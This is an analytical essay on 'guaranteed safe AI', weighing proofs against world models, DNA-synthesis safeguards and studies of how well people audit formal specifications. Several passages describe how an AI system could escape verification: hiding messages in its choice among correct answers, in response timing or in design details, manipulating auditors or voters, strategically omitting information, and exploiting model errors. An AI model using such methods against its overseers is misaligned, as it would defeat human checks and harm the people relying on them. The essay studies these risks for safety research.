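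Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans with high reliability. If such systems are possible, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a driver can cross a city reliably by reacting to each car as it appears, without a model that predicts the traffic, and an AI system could pursue a plan in the same way. The system would also only need to be right about what affects its plan, whereas a verifier's model has to include every effect that could harm someone. And people might not be able to read a model that works well for the AI system.

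### A model that is wrong one step in a thousand

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest how a guarantee could allow for errors in the model. Let ε be the highest probability that the model is wrong at any given step. If someone has proved that a controller meets its specification in the model for n steps, it will meet the specification in the world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

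The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Each further step multiplies this bound by 1 − ε, so the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In that case, what happens in the world is one of the runs that the proof covers, and the specification holds.

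The bound falls quickly as n grows. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the bound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A transformer model with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of error each minute would support only 37 per cent confidence over less than 17 hours. For 99 per cent confidence over the same period, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

The derivation requires ε to be an upper limit on the chance of error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. Errors at different steps needn't be independent, but an average error rate isn't enough. Suppose the model fails exactly once in every 1,000-minute run, at a random minute. The chance of error in any given minute is one in a thousand, yet the chance of an error-free run is zero, not 37 per cent. Now suppose the model is wrong throughout one run in a thousand and right throughout the rest. The average error rate is the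 same, but 99.9 per cent of runs are error-free. A wrong constant, such as the four-hour battery life, is like the second case because it is wrong from the first minute or not at all. For such mistakes, a single probability q that the model is wrong is a better guide than a rate per step.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because an error in the model need not cause harm. A single disturbance of 1.5 falsifies the original transformer model but takes the deviation to 10.5 degrees at most, which is within the margin between 10 and 12. Only a rapid series of such errors would use up the margin. But this reasoning assumes that disturbances never exceed 1.5 even when the model is wrong, which the formula doesn't have to assume because it counts every error as potentially disastrous.

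Shortening the run raises the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and requiring fresh verification before it continues. For one hour (n = 60), the bound is 94 per cent. However, if the operators renew the certificate every hour against the same model, the bound for 1,000 minutes is still 37 per cent. Renewal raises it only if they also use new observations to check whether the disturbances are staying within their limits.

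The footnote takes ε as given, but past records are one possible source for it. If disturbances had stayed within 1 for about 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, the operators could be 95 per cent confident that ε was below one in 1,000, provided that the minutes were independent and later conditions were similar. To be equally confident that ε was below one in 100,000, they would need about 208 days of such records. Equipment may provide firmer limits. A fuse that cuts off the current above a certain level also limits how fast the current can heat the transformer, regardless of demand.

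For learned models, a Bayesian method could estimate ε by adding up the probabilities of the theories under which disturbances exceed the bound. That sum would omit any theory that nobody had included. Experts might instead estimate ε themselves, but then the guarantee would be no better than their judgement.

### Why a planner may find the errors

Like the cost-cutting grid controller, a new controller may take the transformer into states that past records don't cover, and any ε estimated from those records won't cover them either. Its search for better plans can also favour plans the model is wrong about.

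Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in a thousand, and each error makes a harmful plan look safe and score unusually well. Someone who picks a plan at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking a harmful one. A controller that compares 1,000 plans and takes the one with the best score will pick a harmful plan whenever the list contains one. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. This can happen even if the controller has no harmful goal. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar effect in safety specifications as Goodhart's law. A measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

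Over-approximation gives some protection against a controller that exploits errors in the model. When a model makes a single prediction for each plan, the controller can gain by choosing plans whose predictions are too favourable. A model that contains a set of possibilities lets the verifier check each plan against the worst of them, so a plan that is safe only in mild weather is rejected if the set includes harsher weather. The controller can still exploit whatever the set leaves out.

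The same weakness came up in a discussion of bridges in the comments on Dickson's essay. Omohundro had proposed writing engineers' design rules in Lean, so that anyone could check that a bridge follows them. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could look for gaps in the rules while satisfying every one. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of them. Those proofs would protect the bridge only against attacks available to that class.

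Omohundro's example of an attack from outside a model is Rowhammer, which targets computer memory. In the digital model of a memory chip, reading one cell never changes another, but in many real chips an attacker who repeatedly accesses certain cells can flip bits in their neighbours and use this to extract secret keys. Omohundro proposes a formal model of the electrical behaviour underlying the digital model, along with programs that provably avoid the dangerous access patterns.

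The transformer's operators could likewise measure disturbances under the loads the new controller chooses, and widen the model where necessary. If they then retrain the controller on the widened model, it may choose different loads again, and they would have to repeat the measurements.

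## Hard cases: pathogens, people and open environments

Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect that we won't have models that are both sound and useful where the danger is greatest. Their main examples are engineered viruses, human minds and environments in which nobody can list everything that might happen. These are harder to model than an electrical transformer, which can be described by one temperature and a simple equation.

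### Three proposals for DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA from a sequence that a customer supplies. Laboratories use these machines for ordinary research, but someone could also use one to make a dangerous virus. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes terrorists who use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. The paper proposes using proofs to block the attack at every stage. Design software would reject any design that wasn't "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines would not run "without a proof of safety". The paper does not specify what such a proof would show, and Dickson, Ammann and Omohundro each assumed something different in the later debate.

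Dickson interpreted the proof as a prediction of the harm a new virus would do to a person, and argued that the only precise way to make that prediction is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. Dickson cited a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for five years would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one and never interacted. The result would still apply to only one body, while a guarantee has to cover people of every age and medical history.

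Ammann agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody could calculate how often a particular person will cough after an infection, and proposes a cautious test instead. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone, so Ammann would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect people. The test is an over-approximation, because it treats everything that might enter a cell as dangerous, including some helpful gene therapies.

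This requires modelling protein interactions, a far smaller task than modelling the body. The test is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete for every cell type and every genetic variant in the population, and if the model identifies every pair that would let the virus in. It also covers only infection of human cells, so it would not rule out a poison that kills without infecting anyone or a crop disease that could cause a famine.

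Since the test would also reject useful drugs, Ammann suggests allowing a sequence that fails it if researchers have an antibody that neutralises the threat. Machines would block any other sequence that fails, hospitals would be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would watch for outbreaks. Ammann offers this as an illustration and says it was beyond the capabilities of the time. Unlike the original test, which keeps out everything doubtful, the relaxed one would let some threats through, so people would have to trust that a treatment will work in patients and reach them in time.

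In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro wrote that the 2023 paper had certainly not proposed an automatic way to determine which sequences are safe for people. Instead, a biosafety board might draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. The proof would involve no biology. It would have to show that the machine's software compares each order with the list and that its hardware stops anyone from bypassing the software. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys.

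Such a proof looks much more feasible than a proof about infection, but the board has to judge by other means whether each sequence is safe. The machine must also refuse everything the board hasn't reviewed. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of just 100 letters, and much research consists of trying new ones. If the board had to approve thousands of sequences a week, it would need a quick way to judge them, perhaps a test like Ammann's. The board would also be a target. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that advanced AI systems will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that this makes it risky to give small groups too much power.

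Omohundro's account is easier to defend than the 2023 wording, because requiring designs to be "provably safe for humans" does seem to require a prediction about people. The position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues lists machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. A ban on named pathogens is close to Omohundro's list, except that it lets through any pathogen nobody has named. But another passage in the paper, quoted by Dickson, calls for proof that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound for any given sequence, which would need a model of harm. Dickson concluded that nobody should expect provably safe synthesis machines. That seems right for machines that have to recognise harm, but too strong for machines that follow a list.

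### People as a source of uncertainty

Many world models have to include people, whose actions can't be reviewed in advance the way a board can review a DNA sequence before a machine makes it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, especially since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose to keep the model readable by giving up accuracy. For each person, the model contains a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours.

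Suppose 100 homes share a cable that can carry 500 kilowatts, and each home has a 7-kilowatt car charger. If the model lets each household switch its charger on or off at any time, the verifier has to cover the case in which all 100 are on. They would draw 700 kilowatts, so no certificate is possible. A probabilistic model could help, but only if it captures how households' choices are related. If each charger is on with a probability of one in five, independently of the others, about 20 are on at a time, and the 72 needed to overload the cable would practically never be on together. But households that respond to the same cheap night rate don't act independently, and an AI controller that sets the prices could cause the overload itself.

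Ammann accepts this limit, and considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on individuals' actions unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. For the cable, engineers can instead install a device that caps the chargers' total draw at 500 kilowatts, so that the proof holds whatever the households do. Nondeterminism works here because people affect the cable only through their chargers, and a machine can limit the chargers.

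A model can also allow for people adapting to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. That would undermine a safety record based on a million test miles, but a model that allowed for aggressive driving would remain sound.

### Harmful influence

The method is hard to apply when harm depends on how a person responds. Suppose an AI system sends people messages, and the model allows any response to any message. The model then includes a case in which someone reads "good morning" and harms themselves, so the verifier has to reject every message. For the verifier to approve any message, the modellers must exclude some responses, and they need to know enough psychology to exclude only those that can't happen.

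Ammann wrote that the approach targets AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that a system must not exploit it. If the answer was to use such systems only where formal verification works, the commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover.

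Another participant sketched an answer based on Ammann's defence against hidden messages. An AI system could hide a message in its choice between several correct solutions. If 1,024 solutions were equally acceptable, the choice could carry 10 bits. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, and this choice carries one bit. The participant suggested assuming that people are safe from any manipulation shorter than N bits, and limiting how often they use the system.

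The participant acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for N. A thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand bits over a year. A system could also convey extra bits by varying how long it takes to answer. A thousand bits is only 125 characters in a common text encoding, so a limit near that would rule out conversation. The limit restricts only what the AI system chooses to convey, so if the one correct answer to a question is dangerous, the system can deliver it without exceeding the limit.

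Dalrymple keeps psychology out of the model. In 2023 a commenter asked how his plan would stop AI-powered propaganda from making people "effectively insane", since checking whether an argument is misleading seems to require a full account of human values. Writing as davidad, he replied that the superintelligent system would submit a controller and an argument that the controller meets the specification, not arguments about what people should want. People would have settled the questions of value beforehand, with help from AI systems no smarter than themselves.

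The model would also make few predictions about human behaviour, so a controller trained in it could not learn which words persuade people. Dalrymple conceded that someone could misuse the method by adding a detailed model of how the nervous system responds to language. He also planned to penalise controllers for making the world diverge from what would have happened without powerful AI. He argued that when the model is very uncertain about people, a controller can best limit that divergence by leaving them alone. The commenter objected that any useful action has countless knock-on effects, and that it was unclear how a penalty could allow those and still prevent propaganda.

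An agnostic model removes one way for controllers to learn to manipulate people, but those in thesis v1 start out as frontier models, which have already learned from a great deal of human writing. And if the agnostic model contains no facts about persuasion, the verifier can't use it to show that a controller isn't persuading anyone.

In a discussion of the position paper, a sceptic asked what specification would let people radically change their ideas without letting an AI system drive them insane. The sceptic suspected that finding one would be about as hard as specifying human values in full. Dalrymple largely agreed. Until researchers solve that larger problem, he wrote, AI systems at or above human level should influence people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. He accepted that this rules out general-purpose chatbots at that level, but argued that enormous economic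 growth doesn't require them.

His example of a suitable task was a robot that installs solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly altering buildings, and that talks to people only through a highly structured script. A script, like a list of approved DNA sequences, lets people judge every item in advance. If it has 64 sentences, reviewers can read them all in a few minutes, and the robot's choice of sentence carries at most 6 bits. The verifier must still check when the robot uses each sentence, because "The power is off" is dangerous to say beside a live cable. But an instrument can measure whether the cable is live, so this check doesn't require a model of the listener.

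The sceptic replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, for instance by strategically omitting information. Dalrymple had himself pointed out that such a system might encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then prove that the design met the specification. He expected penalising complexity during training to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. The sceptic thought the experiment would show only that nobody had yet found a way the system was unsafe, not guarantee that it was safe.

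Dalrymple thought the most likely failure was a system so constrained that it did nothing. He also acknowledged that tasks like installing solar panels might not be enough to end the period of acute danger from AI.

### Environments nobody can fully describe

A script limits what the robot says, but on a roof the robot can still meet situations its designers never considered. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected more generally, in a comment that Ammann quotes, that safety in an open world "cannot be proved" because it relies on "perfect epistemic uncertainty ...", which is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. The designers may know that one panel in a thousand has a crack, but they can't know exactly how likely the robot is to meet a situation none of them has imagined.

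A proof needs only an upper limit on the chance that the model is missing something important, not a perfect model. The limit would be enough even if it was far higher than the true chance. But someone still has to justify it, and a list of foreseen events is poor evidence about how many unforeseen ones there are.

Ammann's replies mostly concern the specification. Ammann argues that it only has to mark which states are off limits in a particular context, not capture everything people value, and that AI tools can help find gaps in it. These arguments don't address events missing from the world model. Ammann's suggestion of proving that a backup controller can always recover comes closer to addressing them. A slow robot on the ground may be able to recover simply by stopping, which is safe in most situations, whether or not anyone foresaw them. A power grid can't recover this way, because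 a shutdown is the accident the controller is supposed to prevent.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply a similar idea to self-driving cars. The car has to obey a full set of rules in the scenarios its designers have modelled. In other scenarios it has to obey only a smaller core set, using a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. The designers therefore don't have to foresee every scenario, but the car has to detect when it has left the modelled ones. Dietterich's objection applies to that detection step.

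Designers can also make an environment less open. A warehouse robot behind a locked fence faces far fewer unexpected events than one on a street, and the fence helps make the model's assumptions about people true.

Participants in the discussion of the position paper also disagreed about how much of the world a model has to cover. A defender of the approach argued that it only has to predict the variables in the specification. A critic answered that those variables can depend on almost anything else, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the whole world. The defender replied that the difficulty depends on the specification, since cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without modelling the people who use it. That example is convincing, but it concerns software. The defender also thought that AI tools might before long produce a model of the human body detailed enough to prove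 whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, but nobody had built such a model.

### Which applications qualify

Thesis v1 avoided most of these difficulties through its choice of applications. Dalrymple wrote that a suitable area for an early demonstration would probably meet seven criteria:

- Scalability: the problem comes in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today.
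- Known in principle: scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail.
- Predictable in principle: small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the predictions.
- Need for high trust: people hold back from using AI in the area because it is unreliable.
- Bias: the data are free of systemic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Large-scale relevance: automated control could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
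- An existing baseline: people already have approximate or costly methods with which to compare the new ones.

Dalrymple largely concedes Dietterich's point for the demonstrations by requiring that a system be known and predictable in principle. An open environment doesn't meet these criteria because people can't describe it in advance. A synthesis machine that follows an approved list could meet them, but one that has to predict illness could not.

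Some of the programme's candidates fit the criteria poorly. Dalrymple's list includes robots in human environments and the planning of research and development. Ammann also names research and development as a good fit, alongside electricity grids and supply chains. Scheduling a laboratory's equipment might qualify, but planning research also depends on experimental results that nobody knows in advance.

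Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots and an agent that gives medical advice among their example problems for guaranteed safe AI. But they explain that a specification against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. They mention the alternative of forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs.

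### Narrow proofs and wide dangers

The founding documents support Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates use closed domains to show the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to show it is important. Dalrymple aimed for a demonstration "in at least one narrow domain", but wrote that success in all three technical areas would reveal a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI. The position paper cites experts' warnings that advanced AI may threaten human survival, but its first example problem is translating programs from one language to another.

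Both arguments could still be right, because, as Ammann suggests, each application may be narrow while the workflow that produces it is general. Repeated often enough, the workflow could secure computer hardware, software, power, water, transport and DNA synthesis, leaving an attacker few targets. This list includes cybersecurity, which the programme later chose as its focus.

Narrow applications of formal proof protect better against random accidents than against deliberate attacks. Suppose a country has 20 equally important systems and uses proofs to make 19 of them safe. If accidents happen at random, this prevents 95 per cent of them. But an attacker who can choose will target the twentieth, and if one system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the 19 proofs may only delay it. They would still let the defenders concentrate their people and money on the remaining system.

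An AI system might get into any of the 20 through people. If it can't break into a verified power station, it might persuade an engineer to let it in. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep that power from any small group by having secure hardware check formally specified conditions before a dangerous action. Someone must be able to update those conditions when circumstances change, and they suggest a formal voting rule as one way to do this. A system that could persuade enough voters could then change the conditions without breaking any rule.

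One commenter under Ammann's reply welcomed the idea of better software security but thought it was not really an AI safety agenda. Another answered that a company's control over a powerful model is of little use if a hostile state can steal a copy. Verified software could reduce the risk of theft, though it would not make the model itself safe.

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration might help convince governments and companies that AI with quantitative guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years, and could deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. They might then agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. Because the threshold is only 5 per cent, the plan could succeed even if formal verification covered only a small share of valuable work. A working grid controller would be good evidence of that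 economic value, but much weaker evidence that the method can defend against rogue AI, because Dalrymple's criteria favour problems that don't involve the poorly understood biology and unpredictable individuals that make such a defence difficult.

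## What people can check when they audit a model

Even in the fields that best fit Dalrymple's criteria, the verifier's proofs depend on how well people have audited the world model and the specification. This audit is the main check on the model until the controller is running.

### Four different checks

Suppose an auditor reads two lines of the ventilator model. In the first, a person is injured once the power has been off for longer than their ventilator's battery lasts. In the second, the battery lasts four hours. She can check whether the lines mean what their author intended, whether they are consistent with the rest of the model, whether they omit anything relevant, and whether they are true. A readable language with an exact semantics helps with some of these checks much more than with others.

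Writing a model in a formal language helps most with checking the author's meaning, because each line then has one definite meaning that an auditor can compare with the intended one, though she can still misread it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake, but someone who knew only the theorem might not.

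Programs can do most of the consistency checking. If one file gives the battery four hours and another gives it two, the model contradicts itself, and any statement then follows from it, including that every controller is safe. A person who reads one file at a time could easily miss this. A program can search for a run that obeys every rule in the model, and if it finds one, the rules don't contradict each other.

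Readability helps less with finding omissions. A model can leave out traffic lights even if every line is clear, and the auditor has to notice the gap from what she knows about power cuts. To check the four-hour figure, she has to time a battery, because understanding the figure is not evidence that it is true.

### How well people judge formal specifications

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment on whether people can work out what a formal rule allows, which is the check that readability should help with most. In it, 62 people judged rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how quantities may change over time. One rule might require a player to stay two squares from an opponent for the first 20 steps. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a map and a set of rules. For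 each one, they had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules at all.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer. They usually recognised a valid specification, but when the rules allowed a loss, they missed it more than half the time, a mistake that would lead an auditor to approve a faulty model.

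Siu and colleagues also presented the rules as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither format made them more accurate. The 13 people who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The researchers suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if every permitted plan wins.

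Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, but none had tested this on people other than the authors. The few studies they found that did test people all involved participants with some training. In one, students on a specification course interpreted the symbols of a language called Z correctly 89 per cent of the time, but operations with incomplete definitions only 63 per cent of the time. In another, computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned real things. Variables in world models have names like "Injured" to make them readable, so a reader may likewise reason from the word and overlook the definition.

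Making auditors work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, with 55 people and a similar game that had only two possible answers. Some participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before they could answer "valid", or one losing route before they could answer "invalid". They took about twice as long as the control group and scored 66 or 67 per cent, depending on whether they got feedback on their routes. The control group scored 62 per cent, which wasn't significantly different, and guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

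People who wrongly approved a faulty specification had often drawn routes that obeyed it. Drawing three safe routes doesn't show whether the rules also permit an unsafe one. One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and ask whether the rules would stop it. Someone auditing a world model needs to think the same way, because a controller in training will try whatever the model allows.

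These experiments lasted one session, used an abstract game and included many novices. Engineers auditing a grid model would know the subject and have more time. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested people on more familiar material. Their 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, saw short Python functions. Each function came with a line of code, written by a language model, stating a condition that the function's result should meet. Participants recognised 74 per cent of the correct conditions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing such conditions predicted who would do well.

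The hardest case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct output is [1], but the faulty condition required [1, 1]. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw this condition rejected it.

If an AI system drafted 1,000 statements for a world model and 10 were wrong, an auditor with the average participant's accuracy would catch about 5 of the errors and also reject about 260 correct statements. Ammann sees an advantage in having many different people audit an explicit specification, and more auditors would help if they made different mistakes. If five auditors each had an independent 49 per cent chance of catching an error, they would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 59 per cent for an error that only 10 per cent of people notice.

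The study may make auditing look harder than it has to be. Each faulty condition rejects at least one correct result, so a computer could have found these errors by running the functions on enough inputs. The conditions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but people won't necessarily be better at spotting the ones that remain.

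Kaufman and colleagues added a plain-language comment to most of the examples, describing what the condition required, but overall this didn't improve people's judgement. Incomplete comments made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interactive tool to put formal queries about how an AI agent drove among other cars. Most could write suitable queries and understand the output, though some ignored constraints or confused "behind" with "in front of". In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote specifications in Dafny and succeeded in 86 per cent of the tasks when they used an AI tool. Unlike auditors of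 a new grid model, though, the students had tests from the researchers that would pass only if the specification was correct, so they could find out when they had made a mistake.

### Asking about cases instead of formulas

Someone who understands a formula perfectly can still approve the wrong one, because people often haven't settled what they want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. It could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings can be specified formally. Only the person who made the request can say which is right, so no proof can show that the specification matches their intent.

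That person can check examples instead of reading a formula. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for an input that gives them different results, and has the user choose the correct output. In an experiment on benchmark problems, 15 professional developers judged 40 per cent of AI-written code correctly without TiCoder and 84 per cent with it. The study was small, but the effect was far larger than any that Hurley and colleagues found when they had people draw their own examples. One likely reason is that TiCoder picks cases that would reveal a mistake, whereas people may pick cases that confirm what they already think.

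The same method could help define "Injured". Suppose an AI assistant drafts two definitions, and only one covers a cyclist hit by a car at a junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights. The assistant can describe the accident to a doctor or a local resident and ask whether it should count. They can answer without knowing any logic. But if both drafts leave out road accidents, the assistant won't ask about the cyclist, because it only asks about cases where the drafts differ.

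A computer can also test a specification against examples with known answers. The specification should accept the right answer and reject a corrupted one. Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers had given the label "strong" to a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element. The automated test revealed that an empty result would therefore always pass. Across the evaluation, such tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies caused by copying errors.

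These tests require known right answers. For a program, the user can provide them by saying what the output should be. For a model of a grid, many have to come from measurements, because how long a battery lasts doesn't depend on what the modellers want.

### Dickson's forecast and the proofs of 2026

Dickson accepted that AI would speed up proving but saw little evidence that it would soon do the same for modelling and specification. Experts had already put millions of hours into physics, biology and proof systems without producing the models that guaranteed safe AI would need. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would by definition be about as capable as a human expert, so Dickson doubted that even many AGIs would quickly produce such models. If building the models required a superintelligence, they would arrive too late to protect anyone from it.

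Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* compared modelling with programming, where AI assistants were already extremely useful. A modelling assistant could suggest parts of a model, edit existing ones, and generate counterexamples that it expects to surprise the modeller. Ammann cited WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes its model of an environment as a computer program, as evidence that this ability was coming. But Ammann didn't want AI to do all the modelling, because its mistakes or deliberate deception would then enter the part of the system that people have to trust.

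Both were right about proofs. Ammann wrote that AI systems had gone from solving 26 per cent to 63 per cent of a standard set of formal mathematics problems within a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI system, and about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code, according to Xena.

Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that it covered more. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also found that many of the written and formal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways". A reader who hears that Lean has checked a result still has to find out which statement it checked.

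Some statements are very long. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. It argues that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

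This is reasonable in mathematics. Mathematicians already had good reason to believe the theorem, and a mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the formal statement false and so impossible to prove. With a world model, nobody knows beforehand that the controller is safe, and a mistake in the model can make a certificate easier to find. For example, a verifier will approve more controllers if the battery lasts four hours in the model than if it lasts ninety minutes, so a successful proof is no evidence that the longer figure is correct.

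Dickson was too pessimistic about the writing of formal definitions, since AI systems now produce thousands of them. But those mathematical results don't measure whether AI can build true models of physical systems, and neither does success at translating existing documents into formal language. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen that translated the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications and produced verified code from them. In that case the document defines the format, so a faithful translation is correct. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) does address physical systems, through the mathematics of motion, where textbooks already give the laws. An AI system can draft the equations for a grid model, but someone still has to collect facts that no textbook contains, such as the state of the batteries in people's homes.

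### Accurate models that people can't read

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. Even if they are right, the gatekeeper workflow also needs models that people can read. They concede that making a model readable may make it somewhat less accurate, so there may be no model that is both accurate enough and readable enough.

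Formal mathematics has already produced correct work that people can barely use. OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with a Lean proof. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the solution is correct, but they call the written version mostly incomprehensible. Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to produce 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. When an AI company formalised a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on it found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than starting again, so they threw it away and wrote their own version with plenty of help from AI.

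An unreadable world model is a bigger problem than an unreadable proof, because a program can check the proof but people have to trust all of the model. In Axiom's case, people need to read only about 2 per cent of the lines to know what was proved. At two minutes a line, roughly the time Kaufman and colleagues' participants spent on each short condition, one person would need about five weeks to read the 5,600 lines of definitions. A world model of a million lines would take nearly 20 years of full-time work, and the auditor might still miss half of the errors.

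The sphere-packing team could rewrite the code without weakening the theorem, but shortening a world model usually means leaving out detail. The shorter model can remain true if the modeller widens its bounds to cover what she left out, but it then supports weaker guarantees, like the transformer model with seven-degree bands. So even if a highly accurate model exists, every model short enough to audit may be too loose to certify a useful controller. This will depend on the field. A one-line equation already captures much of what matters for grid frequency, but nobody has anything comparable for how people respond to a conversation.

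Engineers could still use an unreadable model, such as a neural network, to look for errors in a readable one. They could search for situations where the network predicts something the readable model rules out, then test the real equipment in those situations. If the network is wrong, they have wasted a test but haven't certified anything unsafe. If they find no disagreement, that is only weak evidence for the readable model, because both models may share the same mistake.

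### The audit aids that the programme funds

The programme has a separate strand for these problems, which ARIA first described as work on human-computer interfaces. It matters more in thesis v2, where Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. The strand aims to let people and AI systems write models together, moving between ordinary language, formulas and diagrams, and to draw out knowledge that experts have never written down or that is spread across several people. For auditors, Ammann wants tools that bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, direct attention to where it is most needed, and show where each change came from. He hopes a small team could then oversee a much larger number of AI agents. Thesis v2 presents these as capabilities to develop and gives no measurements of how well they work.

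Plain-language explanations have done poorly in experiments so far, but TiCoder's results support showing people well-chosen cases. Hurley and colleagues also recommend that software find edge cases automatically. Signal temporal logic is well suited to this because it can measure how narrowly a run satisfies a rule. For the grid, a tool could show auditors the runs in which the frequency falls to 49.21 Hz, just above the limit, so that they can decide whether such an evening is acceptable.

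A tool that finds hidden assumptions could have helped with the ventilator. The certificate assumes the battery lasts four hours, but it would hold for any figure above two, because the only likely power cut lasts two hours. A program could find this threshold by lowering the figure until the proof fails. Instead of judging whether four hours sounds plausible, the auditor would then need to know only whether the battery lasts more than two hours, which a technician could find out in an afternoon. The program could do the same for every number in the model and list those with the least room for error first.

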